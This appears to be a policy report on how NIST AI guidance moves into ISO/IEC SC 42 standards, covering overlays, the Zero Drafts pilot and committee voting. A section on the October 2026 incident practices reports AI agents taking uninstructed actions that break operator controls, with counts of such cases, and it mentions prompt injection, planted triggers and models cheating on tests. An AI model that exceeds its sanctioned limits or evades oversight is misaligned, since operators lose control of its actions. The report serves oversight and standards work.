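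Control overlays are more specific than profiles. SP 800-53 lists individual safeguards, such as limiting what each account may do or keeping records of system activity. An overlay selects the safeguards that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Federal agencies already have to use SP 800-53 for their own systems, so a finished overlay might affect the government's AI agents more directly than an AI RMF profile would. However, the concept paper only outlines the planned overlays and does not include controls that agencies could implement.

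The NIST documents closest to frontier safety research are in the AI 800 series. AI 800-1 covers how developers can anticipate and reduce serious misuse of their models, and AI 800-2 covers how to design, run and report benchmark tests. Because these documents describe methods, researchers can get a method into them more easily than into the AI RMF. The TEVV-Athlon framework, which NIST opened for comment in 2026, also deals with evaluation but comes from the Information Technology Laboratory instead of CAISI, so evaluation researchers have to follow both parts of NIST.

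### Crosswalks and citations in ISO standards

NIST's crosswalks map the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 (on AI risk management), and frameworks from Singapore and Japan, among others. NIST says the crosswalks improve the AI RMF's alignment with other frameworks and international standards.

A company that already assesses AI risks for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can use the crosswalk to find the AI RMF subcategories on the same subject. But passages on the same subject can differ in strictness, as when one requires a documented process and the other only recommends thinking about the risk. The crosswalk also doesn't provide tests that are missing from both documents.

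Crosswalks link existing documents, but NIST guidance can also enter an ISO standard while experts are still writing it. An expert in the working group, who may come from NIST, proposes wording or a citation and names the NIST document as the source. The other experts accept, change or reject the proposal. NIST's texts are convenient for this because anyone can download them free, and works by US federal employees generally have no copyright in the United States. NIST says that standards have explicitly referenced the AI RMF.

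The weight of such a reference depends on where it appears in the standard. ISO distinguishes normative references, which readers need to apply the standard, from the bibliography, which gives background and which a company following the standard can ignore. Its drafting rules allow a committee to cite an outside document normatively if the document is publicly available and the committee considers it widely accepted and authoritative. When NIST points to a citation as a sign of influence, it matters whether the citation is normative or only in the bibliography.

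ISO also distinguishes dated from undated references. If a standard cites the January 2023 AI RMF by date, the citation still refers to that version after NIST revises the framework, whereas an undated citation refers to the newest version. A committee that doesn't want changes in American policy to alter its standard has a good reason to include the date, but it then has to notice when the older text becomes obsolete.

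### The incident practices of October 2026

NIST does not always follow the usual order of workshop, report, draft and final text. Its recent work on AI incidents began in July 2025, when the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and plans for responding to incidents would cover AI. Raunak, of the Information Technology Laboratory, and Cihon, of CAISI, presented this instruction at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 (*AI Incident Management*, 2026).

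More than 400 people took part, from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society. NIST had promised a roadmap and a discussion of definitions, existing playbooks and gaps in current guidance. The speakers included security specialists from CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services, the head of the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported failures) and a researcher from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also took part. NIST's slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to an authority.

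The workshop was also directly connected to a standard, ISO/IEC 25870, which covers the data format for incident reports. In a presentation on the standard, NIST described that project as narrow and the workshop as broad. The project concerns what information a report should contain, while the workshop dealt with managing the whole incident. Workshop participants had already compared reporting systems for software flaws, medical devices and unsafe consumer products, along with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. People working on the ISO text could hear what incident responders needed without waiting for NIST to publish guidance.

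NIST then took the work to its AI Consortium. The consortium began in February 2024 as part of the US AI Safety Institute, with more than 200 member organisations that sign cooperative research agreements with NIST. Its Task Group 8 deals with what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. ExecutiveGov reported that members of this group gave NIST feedback on the practices. NIST also drew on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models.

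The consortium gave NIST reviewers who understand how agents behave in long evaluations. But NIST seems not to have published a draft for people outside the consortium. If so, organisations that build and test such agents could comment on the draft of guidance for their own conduct, while independent researchers outside the consortium could comment only at the workshop, before the draft existed. Limiting review to the consortium saves time, but it is less open than the procedure for SP 800-61.

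On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The other two were the National Security Agency (NSA), which is an intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks and infrastructure. Version 1.0 contains ten voluntary practices, in five stages from preparation to reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy agents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the isolated environments in which developers test models.

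NIST's report on the May workshop, IR 8621, appeared afterwards, probably in early November. It still describes two pieces of future work, convening Task Group 8 and producing a separate document of voluntary principles for agents that exceed their intended task during training and evaluation. The planned document sounds very much like the practices NIST had already issued. Perhaps the staff finished most of the report before October and the agency's review took longer.

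In the same report, NIST says it plans a broader revision of SP 800-61. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. It also plans a community of interest to share experience and suggest topics for guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes further work on tracing agents' actions across connected systems, but none of these plans has a deadline.

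#### What counts as an incident

The October document defines an "SI control incident" (SI is the government's new term for AI) as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight.

An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets somebody's system or information, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, as National Law Review explains. An agent that breaks into another company's server may cause both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident even if nobody's computer security fails. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.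 Near-misses matter for research because they are probably more common than incidents and can reveal a weakness before it does damage.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident. The same applies if somebody has deliberately planted a hidden trigger in the model. Safety researchers need this distinction between an agent that goes beyond its task on its own and one that an attacker has hijacked. In practice, however, an investigator who sees two agents copy the same secret file may be unable to classify either event until she knows why each agent did it.

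An executive of the security company Mitiga criticised this boundary in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He argued that the agencies wrote mainly for laboratories and neglected the companies that agents break into. He has a reason to want more attention for those companies, because his firm sells security services. He is right that the main audience is narrow, but the agencies do advise developers to notify outside parties whose systems an agent compromised. His stronger point is that a victim cannot easily use a definition that depends on the agent's instructions, because the developer has most of the evidence about them.

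He also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and that his own count suggested more than 80. Some of the difference may come from how each side defines a case. A common definition would make such figures easier to compare if developers adopted it and reported near-misses under the same rules.

### The authority of voluntary guidance

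NIST issued the incident practices five months after the workshop, and anyone can now cite them. That speed helps regulators and customers who need a text this year, but it also means that fewer people have had a chance to find mistakes. A company can already copy the definition of a control incident into a contract, for example to require its AI supplier to report one within two days. National Law Review expects companies to do this, and expects insurers and lawyers to adopt the definitions too. It also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

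Frances M. Green, who wrote the article, works on a task force of the NIST consortium. No court has yet confirmed her prediction, and the agencies say that the practices are not legal or compliance guidance. Still, the mechanism is plausible. After an accident, a lawyer can ask why a developer ignored advice from three federal agencies, and the developer will need an answer, even though it had no duty to follow the advice.

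NIST does not certify companies against the AI RMF, and the framework has no pass mark for an outside firm to apply. A company that says it is "aligned with" the AI RMF may have worked through all 72 subcategories or only read the summary. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements that an auditor can check, but they cover only how a company manages AI.

Guidance also changes with governments. In January 2025, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) still described the Generative AI Profile as partly a response to President Biden's order of 30 October 2023. By June 2026, NIST had removed that explanation from its page, although the profile kept its July 2024 date. Only the description changed. The revision of the AI RMF could go further, because political instructions already concern its content and no outside committee has to approve the new text. By switching to "super intelligence",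 the government has already given the October definition a label that an ISO committee working on AI would probably have to translate.

Congress limits NIST's freedom a little by telling it to maintain a voluntary framework and work with outside organisations on it, but leaves the categories, risks and suggested actions to NIST. NIST could therefore quickly fix the definition of a control incident if investigators find that they cannot apply it. A company that has built its procedures around the current wording would have to update them with each change or keep using the old version.

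## How NIST selects topics and drafts proposals for standards committees

NIST can revise its own guidelines at any time, but it gives up that control when it hands a text to a standards committee. A mistake in a published standard is also harder to correct than one in a guideline. NIST therefore tries to judge which topics are ready for a standard, and since 2025 it has drafted some proposals itself through a pilot project called Zero Drafts.

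### The three priority tiers

In its 2024 global engagement plan, NIST sorted AI topics by four considerations: how widely experts recognise the need for an international standard, how much global participation would improve it, how much timely delivery would matter, and whether there is enough science to build on. It weighed these by judgement, without scores, and admitted that the field still needs a rigorous way to decide when a topic is ready.

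| Tier | Topics | What still holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology; test methods and metrics; origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency between AI actors; training data; incident response | Some parts need more research, including red-teaming, watermarking and how to set a risk tolerance |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work | Energy use; conformity assessment; test datasets | Energy use lacks standard measurements; the other two depend on standards that committees have yet to write |
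| Needed, but requiring foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; some human-AI interaction | Basic research |

A topic could enter the top tier even if only one part of it was ready. This matters most for test methods, which NIST calls TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). NIST considered general methods and tests for bias fairly mature, but wanted more research on red-teaming, studies of how AI affects people in realistic settings, measuring whether safeguards work, and which methods suit safety risks. Most safety evaluations of frontier models fall under these less mature parts, so a new test for dangerous capabilities is not yet ready for standardization, even though TEVV is in the top tier.

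Even the mature parts relied partly on unfinished work. NIST cited its own report, AI 200-2, as evidence that test standards had a foundation, but it had not yet published that report. The first public draft under that number, the TEVV-Athlon framework, came out two years later, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Conformity assessment and test datasets are in the middle tier mainly because other work has to come first. A committee can't sensibly choose a dataset before it has agreed what to test. Both topics could move up quickly once a good test standard exists, while energy use needs better measurement first.

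NIST reissued the plan in April 2025, after a change of administration, with only minor editorial changes, and the tiers stayed the same. NIST may still have been too optimistic about measurement when it set the tiers. Agents are harder to test than older, predictive AI systems, and Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, said in May 2026 that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate the older systems, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

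### What makes a research result ready

Four conditions are a reasonable minimum for a test, although NIST's plan contains no checklist for individual results. People need to use the test's main terms the same way, other laboratories need to be able to repeat it, users need to know how large its error is, and experts need to agree on what it measures.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a possible standard, includes the example of an organisation that wants to know whether an AI system is secure but examines only the model. Repeating the test may give the same answer every time and still miss a weakness in the servers around the model. Specialists would call such a test reliable but not valid, because its results are consistent but it measures the wrong thing.

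NIST also warns that measuring a simpler concept can make a test more reliable but less valid. Counting how often a model contradicts a list of facts is easier than measuring whether the model is honest. Two laboratories will probably agree on the count, but a model can mislead someone without contradicting anything on the list.

A capability benchmark might have 200 hacking tasks and a program that checks whether the model completed each one. Its terms are fairly easy to define. Another laboratory can repeat the test if it has the tasks, the prompts, the tools available to the model, and the limits on time and computing power.

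Part of the error can be calculated. If the model completes 60% of the 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. If a regulator treated models as dangerous at 65% or above, this result would not settle whether the model meets that threshold. Halving the interval would take four times as many tasks.

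This calculation treats the 200 tasks as a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter. It also ignores other possible errors, such as faulty answer checks or solutions the model saw during training. Experts can also disagree about what 60% means for a real network, where defenders respond to an attack. So a committee could probably standardise how to run and report such a benchmark today, but it would have much less basis for deciding which score counts as dangerous.

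Red-teaming is less ready for standardization. NIST notes that people in AI use the term inconsistently, and sometimes in ways that conflict with its use in other fields. Two teams following the same written procedure may also find different weaknesses, because the results depend heavily on the team members' skill and how long they keep trying.

The error is also harder to estimate. If a team makes 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. But the team has about a 22% chance of missing an attack that works once in 200 attempts, and a criminal who tries that attack 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. A standard could usefully require a team to report its time, skills and access to the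 model, but 300 failed attempts would still not prove that the model is safe.

An interpretability method meets even fewer of the conditions. If researchers find a pattern inside a model that seems to appear when the model lies, they need examples in which they know whether the model was lying to measure the method's error. In NIST's GenAI Challenge, the organisers can know which content is synthetic, so they can count a detector's mistakes. Interpretability researchers can tell a model to lie, but the pattern may then reflect the instruction or role-playing instead of unprompted deception.

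To repeat the work, another laboratory also needs access to the model's internals, and the pattern may not exist in the next model. NIST acknowledged that researchers have proposed many techniques for explaining AI decisions, but put the topic in its lowest tier. That tier seems right for a standard that would certify models as honest, but a standard for reporting such experiments might be possible sooner.

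### The argument about standardising too early

The main argument for waiting is that a standard can entrench a weak measure. Auditors learn it, companies write it into contracts, and developers train their models to do well on it. Scores can then improve while the danger stays the same. Suppose a committee had approved a multiple-choice biology quiz in 2024 as the test for whether a model helps with biological weapons. Companies would now have recognized certificates for passing a weak test, and a federal agency that preferred its own test would have to explain why.

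Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, made a related argument when it supported NIST's decision to prioritize topics with a "science-backed" body of work. Its members would have to pay to change their procedures whenever a committee corrected a premature standard. They would also face fewer demands until a standard was issued, so they have commercial as well as scientific reasons to support waiting.

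People find many gaps only when they try to write the standard. A researcher will find little to object to in a draft that tells developers to "test for robustness", but if it specifies 300 attempts by people with no security training, she can explain why 300 is too few and why those are the wrong people to make them.

When NIST staff tried to define an AI model for a documentation standard, they had to decide whether the definition covered the separate filters that developers often put around a model to block harmful output. They found no principled way to include some of these filters and leave out others. This problem emerged during drafting and would have been easy to overlook in a list of research priorities.

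Waiting is also a problem because buyers and agencies need something to use in the meantime. NIST says process standards are especially important while good test metrics are missing, so buyers may have to settle for process standards.

The two positions are partly compatible, because the danger of a weak measure comes mostly from approving it and using it in contracts or rules, while the benefit of finding gaps comes from drafting. It therefore makes sense to write detailed drafts early but wait to approve pass marks. However, committee members usually find it easier to edit a complete draft than to start again with a different idea, so a zero draft could favor NIST's choices even though NIST has no special vote.

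### The Zero Drafts pilot

NIST presented the idea for its Zero Drafts pilot at its AI symposium in September 2024 (CADE, *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project*) and launched the pilot on 25 March 2025 (notice republished by IEU Monitoring, 2025). NIST aims to speed up standards development and widen participation by collecting outside views before a committee starts negotiating.

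The process begins with a choice of topics. NIST offered four, listed in ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025):

- documentation of system and data characteristics, for transparency among AI actors
- methods and metrics for TEVV
- concepts and terms for the designs, architectures, processes and actors of AI systems
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content

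NIST chose documentation and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as topics after hearing from stakeholders, and adjusted them to reduce overlap with existing standards projects. It may return to the other two topics if it extends the project. One possible draft on synthetic content would have covered how to measure whether techniques such as watermarks work.

NIST then publishes a concept note or an outline and asks for comments. It writes a full public draft, revises it after further comments, and submits it to a standards body. Anyone can comment by email. Organisations can also hold listening sessions, where people who would not write a formal comment can tell NIST staff what they think. *AI Standards Zero Drafts* (Dunietz) also lists the interagency working group on AI standards and the NIST consortium as sources of input.

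| Step | Documentation | TEVV |
|---|---|---|
| Topic offered | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| Outline published | 12 September 2025 | 29 July 2025 |
| Comments on outline due | 17 October 2025 | 12 September 2025 |
| First public draft | July 2026 | None listed at 30 July 2026 |
| Comments on draft due | 16 September 2026 | No date |
| Submission | Planned | Planned |

The dates for the documentation outline come from Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on standard on documentation* (2025). NIST seems to have originally planned a shorter schedule. This Week Health's *NIST Launches AI Standards Initiative to Shape Future Governance* reported that the project would run until summer 2025, but NIST published its first full draft a year after that. The pilot might still save time overall if a better draft shortens the committee's work.

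NIST narrowed both topics because it judged that practice or research was not mature enough. It first offered "methods and metrics" for TEVV, but its outline for the standard recommends no specific methods. It also removed whole AI systems from the documentation project and kept datasets and models, as it had proposed in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). The pilot therefore applies the readiness test more strictly than the tiers do, and leaves out much of what safety researchers would want.

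### What the documentation draft asks developers to record

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes one template for documenting datasets and another for models. Both are for documents that a developer publishes, even if the dataset or model itself is private. Each template has broad fields, and a "default profile" adds subfields and stricter expectations. Developers must complete the "required" fields to claim conformity, but the templates create no legal duty to do so.

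| Field in the model template | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
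| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

A developer could conform to the base template by identifying its model and publishing nothing else. The default profile asks for more information, including a short description, but a developer could conform to it without reporting any test results.

For evaluation, the default profile recommends that developers explain their methods, describe the test datasets, give results, and say which parts were automatic and which involved people. Results under attack, measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals, and information about outside evaluators and their access are optional. A developer could therefore report a score of 60% on the benchmark with 200 hacking tasks without saying that the true figure could plausibly be 53% or 67%.

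The dataset profile requires an analysis of risks and impacts if people have publicly traced harm to the dataset or to similar ones, but the model profile only recommends one in the same situation. Amironesei and Dunietz give no reason for the difference, and it is hard to see why a harmful model should need less explanation than a harmful dataset. Commenters can catch this sort of flaw when they have a full draft to read.

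The model profile also recommends including incident reports if the model was in use before the developer published that version of the document. It recommends describing each training dataset, but a developer that cannot disclose a dataset may describe only its important characteristics, to the extent that this suits the developer's objectives.

Detailed test results can help a customer decide whether a model suits her purpose, but they can also help an attacker find its weaknesses. Amironesei and Dunietz tell organisations to leave out private and proprietary information and to weigh the remaining trade-offs according to their own objectives. This advice is sensible for a public document, but it gives a developer an easy reason to omit an embarrassing result. A regulator that wants the full evidence would need a separate, confidential report.

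The draft's strongest feature may be its system of profiles. Anyone can write a profile for a particular sector, risk or country. A profile can add fields and make optional ones mandatory, but it cannot relax the base template. For example, a group of hospitals could write one that requires red-teaming results and confidence intervals for medical models. An assessment scheme can also turn recommendations into requirements. Readers would still find it easier to compare documents, because developers have to put the same kind of information in the same field.

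The biggest omission is the AI system around the model. In the draft, a model consists only of its architecture and parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A person using a chatbot also deals with filters, search tools and other software. If a developer tests the model without its filters and then sells it with them, documentation of the model alone may describe behaviour that the customer never sees. It may also miss a failure that appears only when the model can use a tool. Amironesei and Dunietz left systems for future work because they found too little literature to build on, and asked reviewers how to include more components without covering everything.

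NIST also asked reviewers to try the templates on real datasets and models. These trials could show whether two people fill in the same field in the same way. NIST asked reviewers to disclose any use of an AI assistant for their comments, because it wanted experience that an assistant could not easily supply.

### What the TEVV outline covers

In its outline for the other standard, NIST first distinguishes four terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation, the broadest, means judging how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a product against its specifications, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

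A hospital might buy an AI system to summarise patients' notes. The supplier can verify that the system produces summaries of the agreed length and format. The hospital has to validate the system, because only the hospital knows what its doctors need. Either could test the system by scoring it on a fixed set of notes. The system could pass verification and that test, yet fail validation if doctors stop reading the original notes and miss something important.

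NIST gives several reasons why such judgements are harder for AI than for ordinary software. Engineers usually divide a complicated product into parts, check each part, and then check how the parts work together. A large model is itself too complex to analyse this way, and its behaviour can affect the rest of the system unpredictably. People may also use the system differently from the evaluators, which adds uncertainty. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is generally infeasible for large models, so evaluators often have to report probabilities instead.

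The planned standard would tell assessors to report the limits of their evaluations. They should explain what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are, how far the results generalise, and why they chose one objective over another. They should also say how long the results are likely to hold, since both an AI system and its surroundings can change. The organisation that commissions an evaluation should give the assessors enough resources and independence.

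The outline does not recommend a test for any particular danger or set pass marks. NIST considers the field too fast-moving for detailed technical requirements. It plans an appendix listing common methods with their inputs, strengths and weaknesses, but describes the list as "necessarily incomplete". A second appendix would work through practical examples.

This caution avoids making a weak test the standard. It also means that an agency looking for a test of dangerous capabilities would find good advice on how to think about one, but no test it could put in a rule. NIST expects the standard to provide a framework for more specific ISO/IEC standards on AI testing, so its practical value for safety will depend heavily on whether committees write them.

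In August 2026, NIST opened the TEVV-Athlon framework for comment before releasing a full TEVV zero draft. ANSI describes TEVV-Athlon as a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives. NIST is issuing it as guidance, but experience with it could show which parts of the planned standard people can apply.

### What commenters said

NIST's TEVV outline attracted comments from outside the usual standards circles. *ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025) came from the American College of Radiology, an association of more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists. *Leadership Conference Letter to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) came from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations. These letters are some evidence of broader participation, although writing a letter takes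 much less time than attending committee meetings for years.

Industry groups welcomed the project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, agreed with NIST in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that rigorous TEVV is essential for trust in AI. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) thanked NIST for its work on the outline. Their support is unsurprising, since a framework without required tests places few demands on their members.

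Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public AI models, objected that AI evaluation goes beyond TEVV. It listed benchmarking, safety-focused evaluations, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact, among others. The disagreement is partly about wording, because NIST uses "evaluation" broadly enough to include benchmarks and interviews. But the terms are less settled than the top tier suggests if NIST and a company central to AI benchmarking disagree about what TEVV includes.

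The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised NIST's approach to documentation for distinguishing between audiences and considering trade-offs. It thought public documentation in particular could benefit from more standardisation.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on technology policy, was more critical. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, and that NIST should not exclude system documentation. It pointed to several research frameworks on the subject and wanted NIST to at least promise future work. CDT also asked for more practical advice on what to document first and how to adapt the templates to an organisation's size.

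CDT has the better argument about risk, especially for agents, whose tools and permissions largely determine what damage they can do. NIST may still be right that the existing frameworks are too new for a standard. The July 2026 draft describes system documentation as future work, but NIST has set no date for it.

### Submission to a committee

NIST intends to send both texts to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose each one as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept the proposal before starting its own drafting and voting. NIST expects to contribute heavily to the committee work on documentation, but it does not plan to maintain its own version afterwards.

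Neither text appears to have reached INCITS/AI yet. At the end of July 2026, NIST still described submission as a future step, and it had published only an outline for TEVV. The documentation draft is closer to submission, but NIST promised to revise it after the September comment deadline and publish a final version first. NIST may still use late comments in its contributions to the committees, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

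## How ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 makes an AI standard

If INCITS/AI takes NIST's documentation draft to SC 42, the draft becomes an American proposal that other countries can accept, rewrite or vote down. NIST's experts will have to defend it clause by clause. A method from a university or an AI company goes through the same process.

### The committee and its working groups

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), JTC 1 agreed at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok to create SC 42, which first met in April 2018. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, which organises meetings and ballots and has to stay neutral between countries.

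A country can join as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observer, which receives documents and may comment. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were expected at the April 2026 plenary, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's Singapore government press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Attendance is only a rough guide to membership, because observers can also attend and some members do not.

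SC 42's output seems to have grown much faster than its membership. The committee had 6 published documents and 22 projects at the end of 2020. On 22 June 2026, ISO listed 43 published documents and 49 projects, though several projects only revise or amend older texts. About 20 of the 49 were still at the working-draft stage, where experts write the text.

Working groups do most of the writing. A convener chairs each group and tries to bring its experts to agreement. The table shows where the conveners came from in November 2024 and gives an example of each group's work.

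| Group | Subject | Conveners | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Canada | 25870, incident reports |
| WG 2 | Data | United States | 42103, synthetic data |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland | 25568, generative AI risks |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan | 25589, human-machine teaming |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China | 4213, performance metrics |
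| JWG 2 | Testing, with the software engineering committee | United Kingdom | 42119, testing of AI |
| JWG 3 | Health informatics, with ISO's health committee | Japan | 18988, AI in health informatics |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety, with an IEC committee | Italy | 22440, functional safety |
| JWG 5 | Language processing, with ISO's language committee | France, South Africa | 23282, evaluation of language systems |
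| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment, with ISO's committee on that subject | Switzerland, Australia | 42007, assessment schemes |

Dividing the work among groups is awkward for safety research because one method can concern several of them. For example, a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice falls under testing, language processing and trustworthiness. A researcher who develops such a test may have to follow all three groups to keep them from contradicting each other.

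### How an American expert takes part

A researcher cannot join SC 42 on her own. ISO/IEC JTC 1 tells people who want to take part to contact their country's ISO member or IEC national committee. Countries usually have a mirror committee, a national group that follows an international committee's work and decides how the country will vote. INCITS/AI is the mirror committee for the United States. In Germany, the standards institute DIN has assigned the red-teaming project to a national group on trustworthiness, as DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* shows.

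Suppose an American researcher wants the red-teaming text to require testers to report how many attacks they tried. If she persuades the members of INCITS/AI, they can submit her wording as a US comment. If the United States also nominates her as an expert in JWG 2, she can argue for it there. Experts in a working group speak for themselves, not for their country, and they normally settle the text by discussion.

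After the text leaves the working group, countries vote on it, with one vote each. The United States has many of the companies that build frontier models, but its vote counts the same as Ireland's. Running the secretariat through ANSI does not give it a second vote. Organisations in liaison with SC 42, such as MLCommons, can comment but cannot vote.

People outside these bodies see little of the work. All ongoing projects are confidential, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce. But the British body, BSI, publishes new proposals and invites comments on them, and many countries let the public comment on the enquiry draft. An independent laboratory without a seat may therefore see the proposal and then nothing more until the text is nearly complete.

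### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC set the procedure in their joint Directives. The table gives the long-standing rules for an International Standard. ISO numbers each stage and uses those numbers in the stage codes on its website.

| Stage | Decision | Who decides | Approval | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal (10) | Whether to start | SC 42's participating members | Two-thirds of those voting, and at least five must commit to take part | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
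| Working draft (20) | What to put in the text | Experts in the working group | Consensus, without a formal ballot | No fixed period |
| Committee draft (30) | Whether national positions are close enough | SC 42's national bodies | Consensus; if in doubt, two-thirds of participating members voting | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry draft (40) | Whether the technical content is acceptable | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
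| Final draft (50) | Whether to publish | All national bodies | Same as for the enquiry draft | 8 weeks |
| Publication (60) | Final corrections only | ISO and IEC offices | None | A few weeks |

Some details may have changed recently. In May 2026, ISO (2026) announced a single edition of the Directives that would take effect on 5 October 2026 and replace the separate supplements for ISO, the IEC and JTC 1.

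A proposal can win the vote and still fail because too few countries offer experts. This requirement keeps the committee from starting popular projects that no one will write. A researcher with a good idea therefore needs allies in at least five countries, which is hard for someone working in a laboratory to arrange.

The Directives apply two tests to an enquiry draft, and the second also counts observers' votes, so observers can decide whether a draft passes. ISO's August 2026 bulletin describes the threshold more simply, as approval by at least 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). Abstentions do not count. Suppose 28 participating members vote, 20 for and 8 against. The draft passes the first test with 71% in favour. If nobody else votes, it fails the second because 29% of the votes (8 of 28) are negative. If six observers also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 24%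 (8 of 34) and the draft passes.

National bodies send comments with their votes, usually including replacement wording, and the committee has to answer them. The volume seems to have been a problem for SC 42, which set up a group in autumn 2022 just to consider the logistics of resolving comments on committee and enquiry drafts.

The stages also determine how late a research finding can affect the standard. During the working draft, one expert can change the method. After the enquiry draft, the committee can still make technical changes in response to comments, but it then needs a vote on a final draft. If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, the committee can skip that vote. Countries can only accept or reject a final draft, so a team that shows in the last month that models can cheat on a test can at best hope for a "no" vote or a change in the next revision.

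ISO also sets an overall time limit by giving each new project a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months. In the July 2026 list of new work from ISO (2026), the deadline for the enquiry draft of an International Standard on the 36-month schedule (its "limit date") is two years after registration, and the cancellation date is one day later. Committees can ask for more time, so a missed date does not always end a project.

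### Standards, specifications and reports

SC 42 also publishes Technical Specifications, which may contain requirements but are not full International Standards. Committees use them when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet get enough support for a standard. A Technical Specification needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it does not go through the enquiry among all national bodies. The committee reviews it after about three years, compared with the usual five for an International Standard, and can then turn it into a standard, revise it or withdraw it.

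A Technical Report contains only information, such as a survey of methods or a collection of use cases, and needs approval from a simple majority of the participating members that vote. It has no requirements, so a company cannot conform to it.

Most of SC 42's projects on AI testing and generative AI risk are Technical Specifications. This seems the right choice for methods that may be outdated in three years. A federal agency could probably still treat one as a consensus standard, because Circular A-119 bases that status on how the committee worked, not on the document's label. But a developer that dislikes a test could fairly point out that ISO did not consider the subject mature enough for an International Standard.

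### Terms, risk management and management systems

ISO/IEC 22989 defines vocabulary and sets no requirements for developers. It matters because other SC 42 documents reuse its terms, so any gap in it carries over to them. Two amendments are under way. The amendment on generative AI had finished its enquiry vote by June 2026 but was still unpublished, more than three years after ChatGPT came out. ETUC reported plans in November 2025 for amendments on agentic AI, and a second amendment was at the start of stage 20 in June 2026. Until SC 42 finishes that second amendment, a group writing about agents has to use the 2022 terms or invent its own.

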